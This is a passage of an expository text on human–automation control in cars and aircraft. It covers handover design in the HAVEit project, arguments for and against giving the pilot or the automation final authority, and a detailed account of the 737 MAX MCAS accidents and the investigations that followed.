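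The 2012 group traced most mismatches to the system's developers and evaluators rather than to the operator and machine working together. Before the driver gets in, developers have decided what the machine can do, what she may override and what the manual requires of her. She can change few of these decisions while driving. Ijtsma and colleagues make a similar point about aviation, where a supposed human factors problem may be built into the plan of operations, however capable or well trained the people are.

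Exceptions include drunk drivers, who have made themselves unable to drive. Legislators can also force a mismatch on a developer, as the law on overriding did with the group's emergency design.

Evaluators, including courts, judge an event after it happens. They can create a mismatch even where the design was sound, for instance if hindsight leads them to blame a driver for missing something she had no time to see. Their findings also influence the next design. A carmaker has more reason to change the car if an investigator reports that the driver had half a second to react than if the report says only that she failed to brake.

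## How control is divided and handed over

The division of control between driver and car can change within seconds, and so can their abilities. The 2012 group combined ability, authority, control and responsibility in the A2CR diagram and used it to analyse handovers in experimental cars.

### Drawing the diagram

The diagram starts from a horizontal scale, with full human control at the left end and full machine control at the right. Each point in between is a split of control, such as 30% human and 70% machine.

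A long bar above the scale covers the divisions the human can handle, and another below it covers those the machine can handle. In one of the group's examples, the human can handle any division, so the upper bar runs the full length of the scale. The machine can't manage alone and needs the human for at least 20% of the control, so the lower bar stops at 80% machine control. If *m* is the machine's share, the two bars are:

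human: 0 ≤ *m* ≤ 1

machine: 0 ≤ *m* ≤ 0.8

The human and the automation can cope together only where the bars overlap, which here means any *m* up to 0.8. In another of the group's examples, the road is so difficult that the human needs a lot of help, and the overlap shrinks to between 0.6 and 0.8. Neither the driver nor the automation could handle that road alone.

Designers then choose which divisions of control to permit, usually only a few. Each appears on the diagram as a short bar, with a solid outline for the one in use and dashed outlines for the others. Arrows show change authority. A partner with a solid arrow may move the division in that direction, while a partner with a dashed arrow may only propose the move.

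Vertical lines mark how much control each partner actually exercises. A "C" marks the intended division of control, which the car's display might show to the driver. An "R" marks how the operator and the people behind the machine divide responsibility.

Mismatches are then visible. If a short bar extends beyond one of the long bars, the designers have permitted a division of control that one partner can't handle. If the R is near the human end and the lines are near the machine end, the human is responsible for what the machine does. The diagram for a Level 2 car on an empty motorway would look like this.

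The percentages are only illustrative, and a single scale can't show which parts of the task each partner performs. *Towards Highly Automated Driving* (Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues, 2010) called adaptive cruise control semi-automated because it controls the speed and leaves the steering to the driver. A system that steered and left the speed to the driver would sit at the same point on the scale, but taking over from it would require different skills.

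### Deficit and surplus

The two partners' actual shares of control should also add up to 100%. In a control deficit, they add up to less than the situation needs. This happens, for example, when a driver thinks the car is in control while the car's software has recorded the driver as in control. In a control surplus, both partners act as if they were in control.

A control deficit can arise when a driver wrongly believes that the automation has taken over. For example, she presses the button to switch it on and lets go of the wheel, but the automation has not started because the lane markings are too faint, so nobody is steering. A deficit can also arise when nobody is mistaken, for instance if the automation reaches its limits and the driver knows she has to steer but has only just woken up.

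The group considered a control deficit more dangerous than a surplus in a car, because a car without enough control may crash. A surplus mainly annoys the driver, who feels the wheel resist her, and the car can end the surplus by giving her more control.

A surplus is the milder problem only if the car has a clear way of settling conflicts between the driver and the automation. Baltzer, Altendorf and colleagues, in *Mediating the Interaction between Human and Automation during the Arbitration Processes*, describe a car whose automation is turning right while the driver is turning left. A compromise would send the car straight ahead, which could be fatal.

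Drivers are more likely to misjudge who is in control if a car has many modes. In *Beyond Levels of Automation*, Flemisch and colleagues warn that users can tell only a limited number of modes apart, and that engineers should not build every mode that is technically possible.

### The handover rules in HAVEit

The group's cars came from HAVEit (Highly Automated Vehicles for Intelligent Transport), a European project that ran from January 2008 to July 2011. *The HAVEit project* (Schieben, 2012) lists 17 partners, seven vehicles and a budget of 28 million euros, of which the European Union paid 17 million. Drivers could choose between three modes. In assisted mode they drove with occasional help, in semi-automated mode the car managed its speed, and in highly automated mode it also steered.

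The group used A2CR diagrams to show how authority changed with ability:

| Situation | Ability | Modes | Who may change the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | Driver and automation can each do everything | All three | The driver; the automation may only suggest |
| Degraded sensors or surroundings | The automation can no longer do most of the driving | Assisted and semi-automated | The driver |
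| Emergency | The driver would react too late | The automation takes over completely | The automation, but the driver may take control back |

Outside emergencies, the automation could start a handover to the driver if it could no longer cope with the surroundings. Every half second, the car modelled its surroundings, projected them two seconds ahead and checked whether the automation could handle what was coming, according to the project's coordinator, Reiner Hoeger, quoted in *Assisting drivers, saving lives*, a feature from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service.

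The automation could also start a handover if the driver was drowsy or distracted. This seems to break the rule, because it gives more of the task to someone whose ability has just fallen. Hoeger explained in New Electronics' *European project takes another step towards completely automated cars* that the project could not let people say they were too tired to drive and use the automation instead. The car also kept control until the driver responded, so the request was partly meant to rouse the driver.

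A handover counts as complete only when the partner who started it has clear information that the other has taken part. HAVEit called this an interlocked transition, and Schieben compares it to a handshake. Airline pilots do something similar when one announces that they are taking control and the other confirms it.

In HAVEit, if the car started the handover, it sounded an alarm and displayed a message. It withdrew only after it detected a sign that the driver had taken over: hands on the steering wheel, force on the wheel or a pedal, or a press of the button for a lower level of automation.

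If no such sign came, the car carried out a minimum risk manoeuvre. It slowed down, pulled over to the side of the road if it could, and stayed there until the driver took over. It could do this without her because, as Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues explain, every path it planned had to end in a stop within sensor range, in case there was a traffic jam just beyond it.

The handshake is weak because its signs prove that the driver is in contact with the car, but not that she understands the situation. She can grip the wheel without having seen the cyclist. Pressing the button is even weaker evidence, because she can do it without looking up or touching the wheel.

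H-Mode, a related project named after the horse and rider, had stricter rules for changing modes by button. Its prototype had three modes, Tight Rein, Loose Rein and Secured Rein, and sensors measured how firmly the driver held the controls. Baltzer and colleagues report that if the driver requested Tight Rein with her hands off, the car warned her and halted the transition to prevent a control deficit. She could also change modes without the button, by gripping tightly to take more control or loosely to give some up.

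### How drivers managed the handovers

Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues tested an early version in a driving simulator with 16 people. Half drove manually and half used high automation. Participants drove for 50 minutes on a two-lane motorway, mostly behind another vehicle, and occasionally met situations that the automation could not manage.

The drivers using automation took over without serious trouble, and were especially quick when they knew the system's limits and could see that it was about to reach one. They reacted later than the manual drivers to sudden events that the automation had failed to detect. No takeover led to a critical situation, and afterwards they seemed to drive as well as those who had driven manually throughout.

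This is weak evidence of safety, because only eight people used the automation. Even if three in ten drivers were prone to a critical takeover, a group of eight would have about a 6% chance of including none of them. The late reactions also outweigh the successful takeovers as evidence about safety, because an alarm can't help with an event that the car has not detected, and the interlock is then never used.

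The drivers found the system comfortable and easy to understand, but they complained that they still had to pay attention. They said they would rather drive themselves if they had to watch for the system's limits. Some did not notice the visual messages and relied on the sounds.

*How to interact with a highly automated vehicle* (Schieben, Temme and colleagues, 2011) tested the handovers with eight people in a fixed-base simulator. All eight noticed when the car refused a transition and dealt with it safely, which matters because an unnoticed refusal can cause a deficit. The takeover requests were designed too conservatively, which caused some problems.

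Drivers also bring expectations from simpler systems. In *What happens when I push the accelerator pedal?* by Schieben, Flemisch and colleagues (2011), people tried four HAVEit prototypes in a simulator. They expected the pedals and wheel to work in high automation as they had in that prototype's lower modes. After a 15-minute drive, most understood the design correctly, even where it had surprised them, though some designs were harder to learn than others. A real driver might be surprised on the road while still learning how the system works.

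### An override the driver cannot use

The legally required override left the driver with more authority than ability in an emergency. The designers could not have removed this inconsistency by changing her authority.

According to eeNews Europe's *Highly automated driving takes shape*, the HAVEit researchers said the driver remained completely responsible at all times. If she is responsible for the whole task but able to do only part of it, her responsibility exceeds her ability, whatever she is permitted to do. The override also gives her more authority than ability, but removing it would leave her with more responsibility than authority. To be consistent, the design would have had to relieve her of responsibility for those seconds, which engineers had no power to do.

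Letting the driver override the car's emergency manoeuvre has some value, because the car can be wrong about the emergency or about the driver. If it brakes hard for a shadow, the driver may be able to take over. But in a real emergency, the override also lets a driver who has just woken steer out of a manoeuvre that would have saved her.

### Predicting ability ahead of time

HAVEit assessed the driver's state during the trip, but its handshake tested her readiness only after the alarm. Flemisch and other researchers in Aachen, Germany, have since tried to predict whether a handover will succeed. In *Confidence Horizon for a Dynamic Balance Between Drivers and Vehicle Automation*, Herzberger, Usai and Flemisch (2022) have the car estimate how far along the road the automation can drive safely and the point from which the driver could take over. The distance between the two is a safety buffer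 if the driver's point comes first, but if the automation's limit comes first, neither can drive that stretch safely.

A car travelling at 130 km/h covers about 36 metres per second. If its automation can cope for another 300 metres, a driver who needs six seconds to get ready will be ready after 217 metres, with 83 metres to spare. If she is absorbed in a game and needs ten seconds, she will be ready after 361 metres, which is 61 metres too late.

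In the first case, the car warns the driver in two stages. In the second, it uses the remaining distance for a minimum risk manoeuvre instead of attempting a handover. It does the same if the driver does not want to take over, or if it calculates that she probably won't grasp the situation in time. Herzberger and colleagues would then have the car tell her that she may not take over, whereas HAVEit had to leave the driver that permission.

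The driver's point is hard to estimate. The Aachen researchers studied where people look just after a takeover request for clues, running two simulator studies with 88 people in total. Participants supervised a Level 2 car at 130 km/h for 15 minutes, until a broken-down car appeared in their lane and fast traffic blocked the lane to the left. The researchers gave about half the participants Tetris on a tablet. Of the 42 people without the game, 31 took over safely, compared with 16 of the 46 who were given it.

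These figures show how far one distraction can reduce a driver's ability while the driver's duty stays the same. They don't show how often real drivers would crash, because the researchers set up the situation so that about half would fail. Takeovers failed most often when the driver's gaze started at the central display. But most of the exact glance sequences occurred in only a few people, so a carmaker could not yet rely on them.

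The researchers then tested the confidence horizon with 20 people, who each faced a broken-down car on a motorway and a crossing vehicle at a rural junction. Six drivers had a car that sounded an alarm and switched the automation off at once. Seven had one that also braked if they did not respond. The other seven had a car that assessed their readiness and could give a second warning, wait, or stop early. Drivers in the last two groups could override the automatic braking.

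The researchers had expected the car that judged readiness to produce the most successful takeovers. At the junction it did better than the simple alarm, but on the motorway it did worse. With so few drivers, chance could explain either result. All three groups did better the second time they met each situation, so practice may matter as much as the design.

The study also produced a possible test of readiness. Of the successful drivers, 87% looked at the road, gripped the wheel and then acted sensibly. Acting sensibly is close to the definition of success, but looking and gripping alone still identified 82% of the takeovers correctly. The researchers found the pattern by going back over the same drivers' data, so it would probably work less well with new drivers. Even at 82%, the test would be wrong about nearly one driver in five, and the car would either hand control to someone who was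 not ready or stop for someone who was.

The 2022 design displayed both points on the windscreen, so the driver could at least see the prediction. When the researchers asked 12 people how such a car should communicate, only one wanted to see both points. Half would never show either, partly because they found a prediction of their own ability confusing or uncanny.

Other researchers predict how long a driver needs to take over and time the warning accordingly. Liang's *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets* develops time budgets that vary with the driver and the situation. A longer budget isn't always better, because a driver warned too early may become less alert again before she has to act. By mid-2026 such budgets looked promising but still needed more research.

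## Who should have final authority, the pilot or the automation

The law required HAVEit's designers to let drivers override the car, even in emergencies too fast for the drivers to handle. That law reflects the maxim that the human must have final authority over the automation. Human factors researchers developed the maxim mainly for aviation, where it means that the pilot's decision prevails if the pilot and the computer disagree about what the aircraft should do.

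### The case for the maxim

US law gives responsibility and authority to the same person. Under section 91.3 of the aviation regulations (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), the pilot in command is "directly responsible for, and is the final authority as to," the aircraft's operation. In an emergency that requires immediate action, she may depart from the flight rules as far as she needs to, but she must send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report if it asks for one.

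Billings defended the pilot's authority as fair, because the pilot answers for the flight, and as safe, because someone must be able to step in when the automation fails. The pilot is well placed to do so because she is on board and knows things about the flight that the designers could not. But the safety argument holds only if the pilot is usually right when she and the automation disagree, and has time to act. People often leave this premise unstated. If the automation is usually right in a certain kind of emergency, giving the pilot final authority then will lead to deaths.

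Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) places the maxim on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to object and acts unless they do. The maxim permits level 5 but not level 6.

Inagaki also reports William Rouse's 1988 objection that someone with enough attention to spare to instruct and monitor an automatic aid could probably do the task without it. The people who most need help are therefore the least able to ask for it. In a 1993 experiment that Inagaki cites, people who grew tired while doing several tasks at once became less likely to switch on the automation when they were supposed to.

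### A probability argument

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, developed the objection mathematically, using the example of a driver who has not reacted when the car ahead brakes hard. The computer could warn her or apply the brakes itself.

The traffic situation is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either taking action (A) or not (NA). Quotation marks indicate the computer's judgement. P("U"|U) is the probability that the computer recognizes an unsafe situation, and P("U"|S) is the probability that it mistakes a safe situation for an unsafe one. The computer checks the traffic first. If it finds "U", it checks the driver, and it intervenes only if it also finds "NA".

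Let IA mean that the driver initiates the necessary action after a warning. If the computer's two checks fail independently, the probabilities of preventing an accident when the situation is unsafe and the driver is doing nothing are:

warning: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(IA|warning)

automatic braking: P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Automatic braking is at least as effective because it does not depend on the driver's response. But the computer can also intervene when the road is safe and the driver has no reason to brake. The probability is the same for both designs:

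false intervention: P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

A false warning is annoying and may teach the driver to distrust the system. False braking is worse because another car may hit hers from behind.

Inagaki and Sheridan gave no numerical example, so these values are only illustrative. If P("U"|U) is 0.95, P("NA"|NA) is 0.98 and P(IA|warning) is 0.7, automatic braking prevents 93.1% of the accidents and a warning prevents 65.2%. If P("U"|S) is 0.01, both designs intervene falsely in just under 1% of safe situations.

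The choice between the designs also depends on how common danger is, which the equations leave out. Suppose the computer assesses a million situations in which the driver is not braking, and 1,000 of them are dangerous. Automatic braking prevents 931 accidents and a warning prevents about 652, a difference of 279. But with automatic braking, the car also brakes about 9,790 times when there is no danger, or 35 times for each additional accident it prevents. That may be acceptable if false braking usually just startles people, but not if it often causes a collision.

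If the driver has no time to respond to a warning, P(IA|warning) is zero, and automatic braking prevents all 931 additional accidents, with between ten and eleven false brakings for each one prevented. The case for giving the machine authority therefore becomes stronger as the person's ability falls. It also becomes stronger as false alarms become rarer. With a P("U"|S) of 0.0001, the original comparison would involve about one false braking for every three additional accidents prevented.

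This is an objection to *final* human authority, and only in some situations. It doesn't justify overruling a driver who has seen the danger and has time to deal with it. Inagaki and Sheridan also wrote that it may be unwise to blame a person who had almost no time to decide and act just because she had been given full authority.

Inagaki applied similar reasoning to an engine failure during takeoff. If the engine fails below a speed called V1, the pilot should stop. Above V1, she should take off and make an emergency landing. She may have only one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand it, decide and begin to stop. Inagaki modelled the expected losses from mistakes, allowing for false alerts and for pilots who misread the situation or hesitate. Well below V1, the pilot should decide. Close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. At speeds in between, who should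 decide depends on the circumstances.

A better display would help the pilot. An "Engine failure" message requires the pilot to stop the takeoff if the plane is below V1 but continue if it is above, so Inagaki proposed displaying "Go" or "Abort" instead. But in experiments by Inagaki, Takae and Moray, decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with transfers of authority between person and computer.

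### Hard and soft limits

A machine can also stop people from doing something dangerous. In Inagaki and Sheridan's example, a driver starts to change lanes without noticing a faster car coming up behind. With hard protection, the computer ignores her steering for a while. With soft protection, it makes the wheel stiffer, but she can overcome the resistance. If BO means that she breaks off the lane change, the probabilities of preventing a collision are:

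hard protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

soft protection: P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(BO|soft protection)

Hard protection, which blocks lane changes the computer judges unsafe, prevents at least as many collisions as a system the driver can override, but it leaves the driver unable to change lanes if the computer is wrong. In driving-simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept hard protection against lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggested that people accept a machine doing what they have failed to do, but dislike it forbidding what they want to do. The computer never made a mistake in these experiments, so the results could not show how drivers would react to being wrongly stopped.

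Airliners use both limits that the pilot can override and limits that she cannot. In normal operation, computers on an Airbus A320 prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or, with the flaps up, pulling more than 2.5 times the force of gravity. They also prevent her from stalling the aircraft by raising the nose so far that the wings lose lift. Engineers call these limits flight envelope protection. On a Boeing 777, the control wheel becomes harder to turn beyond about 35 degrees of bank, but the pilot can still bank further.

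A hard limit can make a pilot more capable. If a mountain appears ahead, an Airbus pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers will stop the aircraft from stalling. A pilot without that protection has to find the limit herself. Soft limits help when a pilot must exceed the normal limit to survive. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific, and its crew pulled out of the dive at roughly five times the force of gravity. The aircraft was badly damaged but landed safely. A defender of hard limits could reply that a limit on bank might have prevented the dive.

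Hard limits are most dangerous when the computer is wrong. In 2008, false readings of an Airbus A330's angle to the oncoming air caused its computers to push the nose down twice over Western Australia, and more than 100 people were injured. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the aircraft did not respond. He was the flight's legal commander and was responsible for it, but for those moments he had no effective authority over the aircraft's pitch and could not correct it.

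Section 91.3 makes the pilot the final authority, but it does not specify which kind of limit manufacturers should build, and it cannot ensure that the aircraft will carry out the pilot's commands. An airline rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the captain full authority "without limitation, over other crewmembers", but this does not enable the captain to override software.

Physical force does not help a pilot who does not understand what the automation is doing. Inagaki describes the 1994 crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya, Japan. The pilot had accidentally instructed the autopilot to abandon the landing but was still trying to land. He pushed the nose down, and the autopilot corrected for this as if it were a disturbance. He had the authority to cancel the instruction but did not follow the right procedure for doing so.

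### Avoiding the ground automatically

Automatic ground collision avoidance on combat aircraft is a strong case for machine authority. In the version Inagaki describes, the computer warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground. It takes control and flies the aircraft away from the ground only if the pilot does not manoeuvre aggressively.

The US Air Force introduced such a system on its F-16 fighters in 2014, and by 2020 it was credited with saving about ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived until the system pulled it out. The pilot was still formally in command but unable to fly, so the aircraft would have crashed if final authority had stayed with the pilot.

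The system also benefits from waiting until the last moment. Inagaki and Sheridan noted that a computer can reduce false alarms by collecting information for longer, but this leaves a person less time to respond to a warning. The delay matters much less if the computer acts by itself. Avoiding the ground is also easier than avoiding other aircraft, because terrain doesn't move and the computer can look it up on a map.

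A count of saves does not include unnecessary interventions or crashes the system failed to prevent. Fighter pilots also lose consciousness in ways airline pilots almost never do. The record is good evidence for machine authority when the pilot is incapacitated or about to hit the ground, but it is of little use for judging disagreements with an alert crew that has several minutes to solve a problem.

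### MCAS and its single sensor

Two Boeing 737 MAX crews faced that kind of problem. A Lion Air flight crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, one purpose of MCAS was to make the MAX feel so similar to its predecessor that pilots would not need simulator training.

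MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It activated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack was high. The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, and a wing stalls if that angle becomes too large. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, a replacement sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair company had miscalibrated it.

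Boeing originally allowed MCAS to move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees, out of a possible 4.2 degrees of nose-down movement. Engineers call this limit the system's authority. Boeing raised it to 2.5 degrees after flight tests showed that MCAS needed to move the stabilizer further at low speeds. MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilot adjusted, or "trimmed", the stabilizer with the electric switches. KNKT calculated that two uncorrected activations could bring the stabilizer to its nose-down limit.

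Pilots could still overrule MCAS by trimming the nose back up with the electric switches, or by turning off electric trim with two cutout switches and using a hand wheel. But they could no longer stop it by pulling back on the control column, which normally kept the electric system from trimming the nose down. Boeing disabled this function while MCAS was operating because a pilot approaching a stall might be pulling back just when MCAS was supposed to act.

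Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS. In March 2016, the company proposed leaving it out of the crew manual and the list of differences between the MAX and earlier 737s, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background, that pilots would not normally encounter it and that existing procedures would cover a failure.

The aircraft also lacked a working message to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing's approved design included the message, but because of a software error it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator that Lion Air had not chosen.

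### The pilot in the safety analysis

The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) was a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Its *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces the assumption that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds, taking one second to recognize the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would have moved only a little over one degree by then.

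The four-second figure came from FAA guidance on how long test pilots should *wait* before correcting a failure. Test pilots know which failure is coming and what to do about it. JATR found no study to support using these times for ordinary flights. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took much longer to respond, even to events they were expecting.

KNKT compared Boeing's assumptions with two flights of the same Lion Air aircraft. The crew that flew it the evening before the accident faced the same sensor fault and landed safely.

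| Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would recognize and correct the movement within seconds | Both captains first pulled back within about three seconds, but the earlier crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the solution |
| Pilots could control the aircraft with the column alone | On the accident flight, the first officer pulled with a force of 103 pounds and the aircraft still descended; the regulatory limit was 75 pounds |
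| Pilots would trim until they no longer had to pull | The first officer trimmed too briefly, so each activation added to the last |
| Repeated activations would be no worse than one | The repetitions increased the crew's workload and moved the stabilizer further out of position |
| Pilots would remember the procedure for a runaway stabilizer | The accident crew never used it; the stabilizer kept stopping and starting, unlike in a typical runaway |

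Boeing had tested a false activation in a simulator, but only up to the original 0.6 degrees. It had not simulated repeated activations or the false sensor reading that would cause them. On the real flights, that reading also made the control column shake and triggered warnings about speed and altitude.

These assumptions affected how many sensors MCAS needed. Boeing classified a false activation as "major" in normal flight, so it did not have to carry out the most detailed failure analyses or give MCAS a second sensor. For less common flight conditions, it used the more serious category "hazardous", which limited the probability of failure to one in ten million. To meet this limit, Boeing counted a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, which JATR said was not standard practice. The system itself then had to meet a limit of only one in ten thousand.

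The angle-of-attack sensors were fairly reliable. KNKT reports that the stick shaker, which warns of a stall by shaking the control column, activated 25 times on 737s in 17 years and more than 240 million flight hours, or about once per ten million hours. Faulty angle-of-attack readings caused most of these activations. But regulators generally require failures that could destroy an aircraft to be about a hundred times rarer, so the sensors' record was good enough only if pilots could be relied on to handle sensor failures.

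MCAS had more authority than ability, because it could move the stabilizer repeatedly but could not detect a faulty sensor. The pilots also had more authority than ability, because they were allowed to turn MCAS off and had the switches to do so, but lacked the information to identify the problem in time. They remained responsible for the whole flight, so their responsibility also exceeded their ability. Their formal authority satisfied section 91.3 throughout.

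Inagaki and Sheridan argue for machine authority when the machine's judgement is reliable and the person has too little time. Neither condition held in these accidents, so they do not refute the argument. The model also treats each false alarm as a separate event with its own probability, but a miscalibrated sensor makes the same error every time, so after the first false activation, another was almost certain.

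### What investigators concluded about the crews

KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Most concerned the design, certification, repair and maintenance of the aircraft, but one was the crew's flying, use of checklists and communication. The captain had been countering MCAS by trimming the nose up, but he handed control to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer had taken about four minutes to find a checklist whose opening steps he should have known by heart, and his difficulty in handling aircraft was already noted in his training records.

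The earlier crew did better, but they had several advantages. The captain had discussed the sensor replacement with an engineer before takeoff, and a third pilot in the cockpit noticed that the aircraft was diving. After landing, the captain did not record the stick shaker or that the crew had used the cutout switches, so neither the maintenance staff nor the next crew learned of them. KNKT emphasized that its report was not meant to assign blame.

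The Ethiopian crew knew more than the Lion Air crews had, because in November 2018 the FAA had ordered operators to add runaway trim instructions to the flight manual. The engines had stayed near takeoff power, and the aircraft was flying far too fast. The pilots used the cutout switches but could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

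Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, gave the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but objected that Ethiopia had left out the crew's performance. The NTSB believed the pilots could have recovered by following existing procedures, including using electric trim and reducing thrust. It also attributed the sensor's failure to a collision with an object, probably a bird, whereas Ethiopia blamed an electrical fault.

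JATR reviewed the certification of the MAX rather than the pilots' conduct, but its findings are relevant to the dispute. It noted that the trim wheel becomes harder to turn as the aircraft flies faster and the stabilizer gets further from its correct position. Pilots who use the cutout switches before restoring the trim electrically can then adjust it only with the wheel. JATR recommended that the FAA check whether the procedure sufficiently emphasized using electric trim first. It also found that the wheel in Boeing's engineering simulator did not reproduce the forces on a real one.

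This supports the NTSB's claim that electric trim could have saved the aircraft. It also makes the crew's mistake easier to understand, since they had carried out the best-known part of the procedure and it had not saved them. The NTSB judged ability by what the procedures made possible, which is a weaker standard than what an ordinary crew would probably manage amid several alarms. One of the three crews that faced false MCAS activations in these events recovered.

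The NTSB had criticized Boeing's assumptions before Ethiopia finished its investigation. In September 2019 it called for better flight testing of systems like MCAS, as Engineering News' *Regulators’ 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* reports. It also wanted manufacturers to consider how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. The NTSB's criticisms of the design and of the Ethiopian crew are consistent, because a manufacturer can expect too much of pilots in general even if one particular crew could have done better.

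### Changes to the aircraft and the law

An FAA review (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as its first two safety issues. Before the MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. Boeing also limited MCAS so that pilots can always counter it with the control column, and the FAA required simulator training. These changes reduced MCAS's authority and increased the pilots' ability.

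The certification process needed changes too. JATR found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents when it expanded MCAS, and that the FAA's knowledge of the system was fragmented. JATR believed that if the FAA's specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded further analysis and discovered that the stabilizer could overpower the pilot's controls.

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew. It also requires the FAA to check a manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating certain safety findings to that manufacturer. In August 2024, the FAA revised its rules on system safety assessments. JATR had urged it to do so quickly because an advisory committee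 had proposed changes in 2001.

In the criminal case, Boeing admitted in January 2021 that two of its technical pilots had misled the FAA group that decided on pilot training. It agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in fines and compensation to avoid prosecution. A jury acquitted one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, in 2022. Prosecutors later concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement. A judge rejected a proposed guilty plea in 2024, and the government then made a new agreement with the company. The judge dismissed the charge in November 2025, and families of the victims asked an appeals court to overturn the dismissal.

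In the civil cases over the Ethiopian crash, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families, who gave up their claims for punitive damages. Boeing settled most of these cases. In the first to reach a jury verdict, in November 2025, the jurors had to decide only how much Boeing owed, not what the pilots should have done. They awarded one victim's family more than 28 million dollars.

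## Counting mismatches in models of who does what

Boeing relied on pilots to notice and correct a false MCAS activation, but the crew manual did not mention MCAS. Automation often gives people extra work that nobody has written down. Researchers at Georgia Tech developed a way to look for such work at the design stage. They list the tasks in an operation, record who performs each one and who is responsible for the result, and then simulate the operation.

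### How the simulation works

The researchers named their method Work Models that Compute (WMC). Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies* describes an early version from a project for NASA that ran from 2006 to 2010. A WMC model consists of resources, actions and agents. A resource is a changeable fact about the world, such as the aircraft's airspeed. An action is a piece of work that one agent, human or automated, does at one time. It uses the values of some resources and changes the values of others.

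If a pilot controls the airspeed by hand, the model needs one action, "Control Airspeed", and one resource, the airspeed itself. If the autopilot takes over, it performs that action instead, many times a second. But the pilot has to tell the autopilot what speed to aim for, so the model also needs a second resource, the target speed, and a second action, updating it. In Johnson's example, each update takes two seconds and is due every minute or after an instruction from air traffic control. Controlling the speed is "taskwork", which is necessary however the pilot and autopilot divide the work, while updating the target is "teamwork", which is necessary only because they share it.

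Every action has a duration, a priority and a time when it is next due. The program keeps the actions in a list, runs whichever is due first, gives it a new due time and returns it to the list. Some due times depend on the flight. For example, a pilot who plans ahead works out the shortest time in which the aircraft could reach the next waypoint (a point on the planned route), and checks progress after that time. If the waypoint is 20 nautical miles away and the aircraft's maximum speed is 360 knots, the next check is due in 200 seconds. If the aircraft flies at 300 knots, it will have 3.3 miles left by then, and another check is due 33 seconds later.

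The modeller also gives each action an executing agent, who performs it, and a responsible agent, who answers for its outcome. Users of WMC say that the executing agent has "authority" over the action, in the narrow sense of a job assignment. If the two agents differ, there is a mismatch, and the responsible agent must monitor the other. Johnson's team wrote these monitoring actions into the model themselves. In the version Ijtsma and colleagues used in 2015, the program creates them automatically wherever it finds a mismatch.

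Researchers describe the work separately from the agents, so they can reassign a task without rewriting it. According to *Work models that compute to describe multiagent concepts of operation* (2014), the program can even assign actions to agents while a simulation is running.

### A static and a dynamic measure

Johnson measured mismatches in two ways. The static measure comes straight from the list of assignments. If *e*(*f*) is the agent who executes a function *f*, and *r*(*f*) is the agent responsible for it, then:

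static measure = number of functions for which *e*(*f*) ≠ *r*(*f*)

A function here is a group of related actions, such as all those involved in managing waypoints. The dynamic measure comes from running the simulation and is the number and total duration of the monitoring actions that the responsible agent performs because of mismatches.

A single mismatched function gives a static measure of only one, but it can cause a great deal of monitoring. If the automation manages the waypoints and the pilot is responsible for the result, she has to follow the aircraft's progress, check the distance to the next waypoint and confirm that the automation is heading for the right one. She repeats these checks throughout the approach.

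The dynamic measure also shows when the work arises. A pilot who can easily make ten checks over half an hour may be unable to make them all in the minute before landing. *Modeling human automation function allocation* argues that some effects of dividing work are visible only in a detailed simulation or in real operations, especially when the agents' tasks are tightly linked.

### Four ways to fly one approach

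Johnson's team applied both measures to a simulated Boeing 747-400 approaching Los Angeles. Each flight began at 31,000 feet, about 30 nautical miles before the point where the descent should start, and ended 150 feet above sea level, just before landing. In normal conditions this took about 28 minutes. The team compared four divisions of work:

- In the highly automated cockpit, the automation received instructions directly from air traffic control and followed the route and the planned descent. The pilot confirmed the instructions and monitored the flight.
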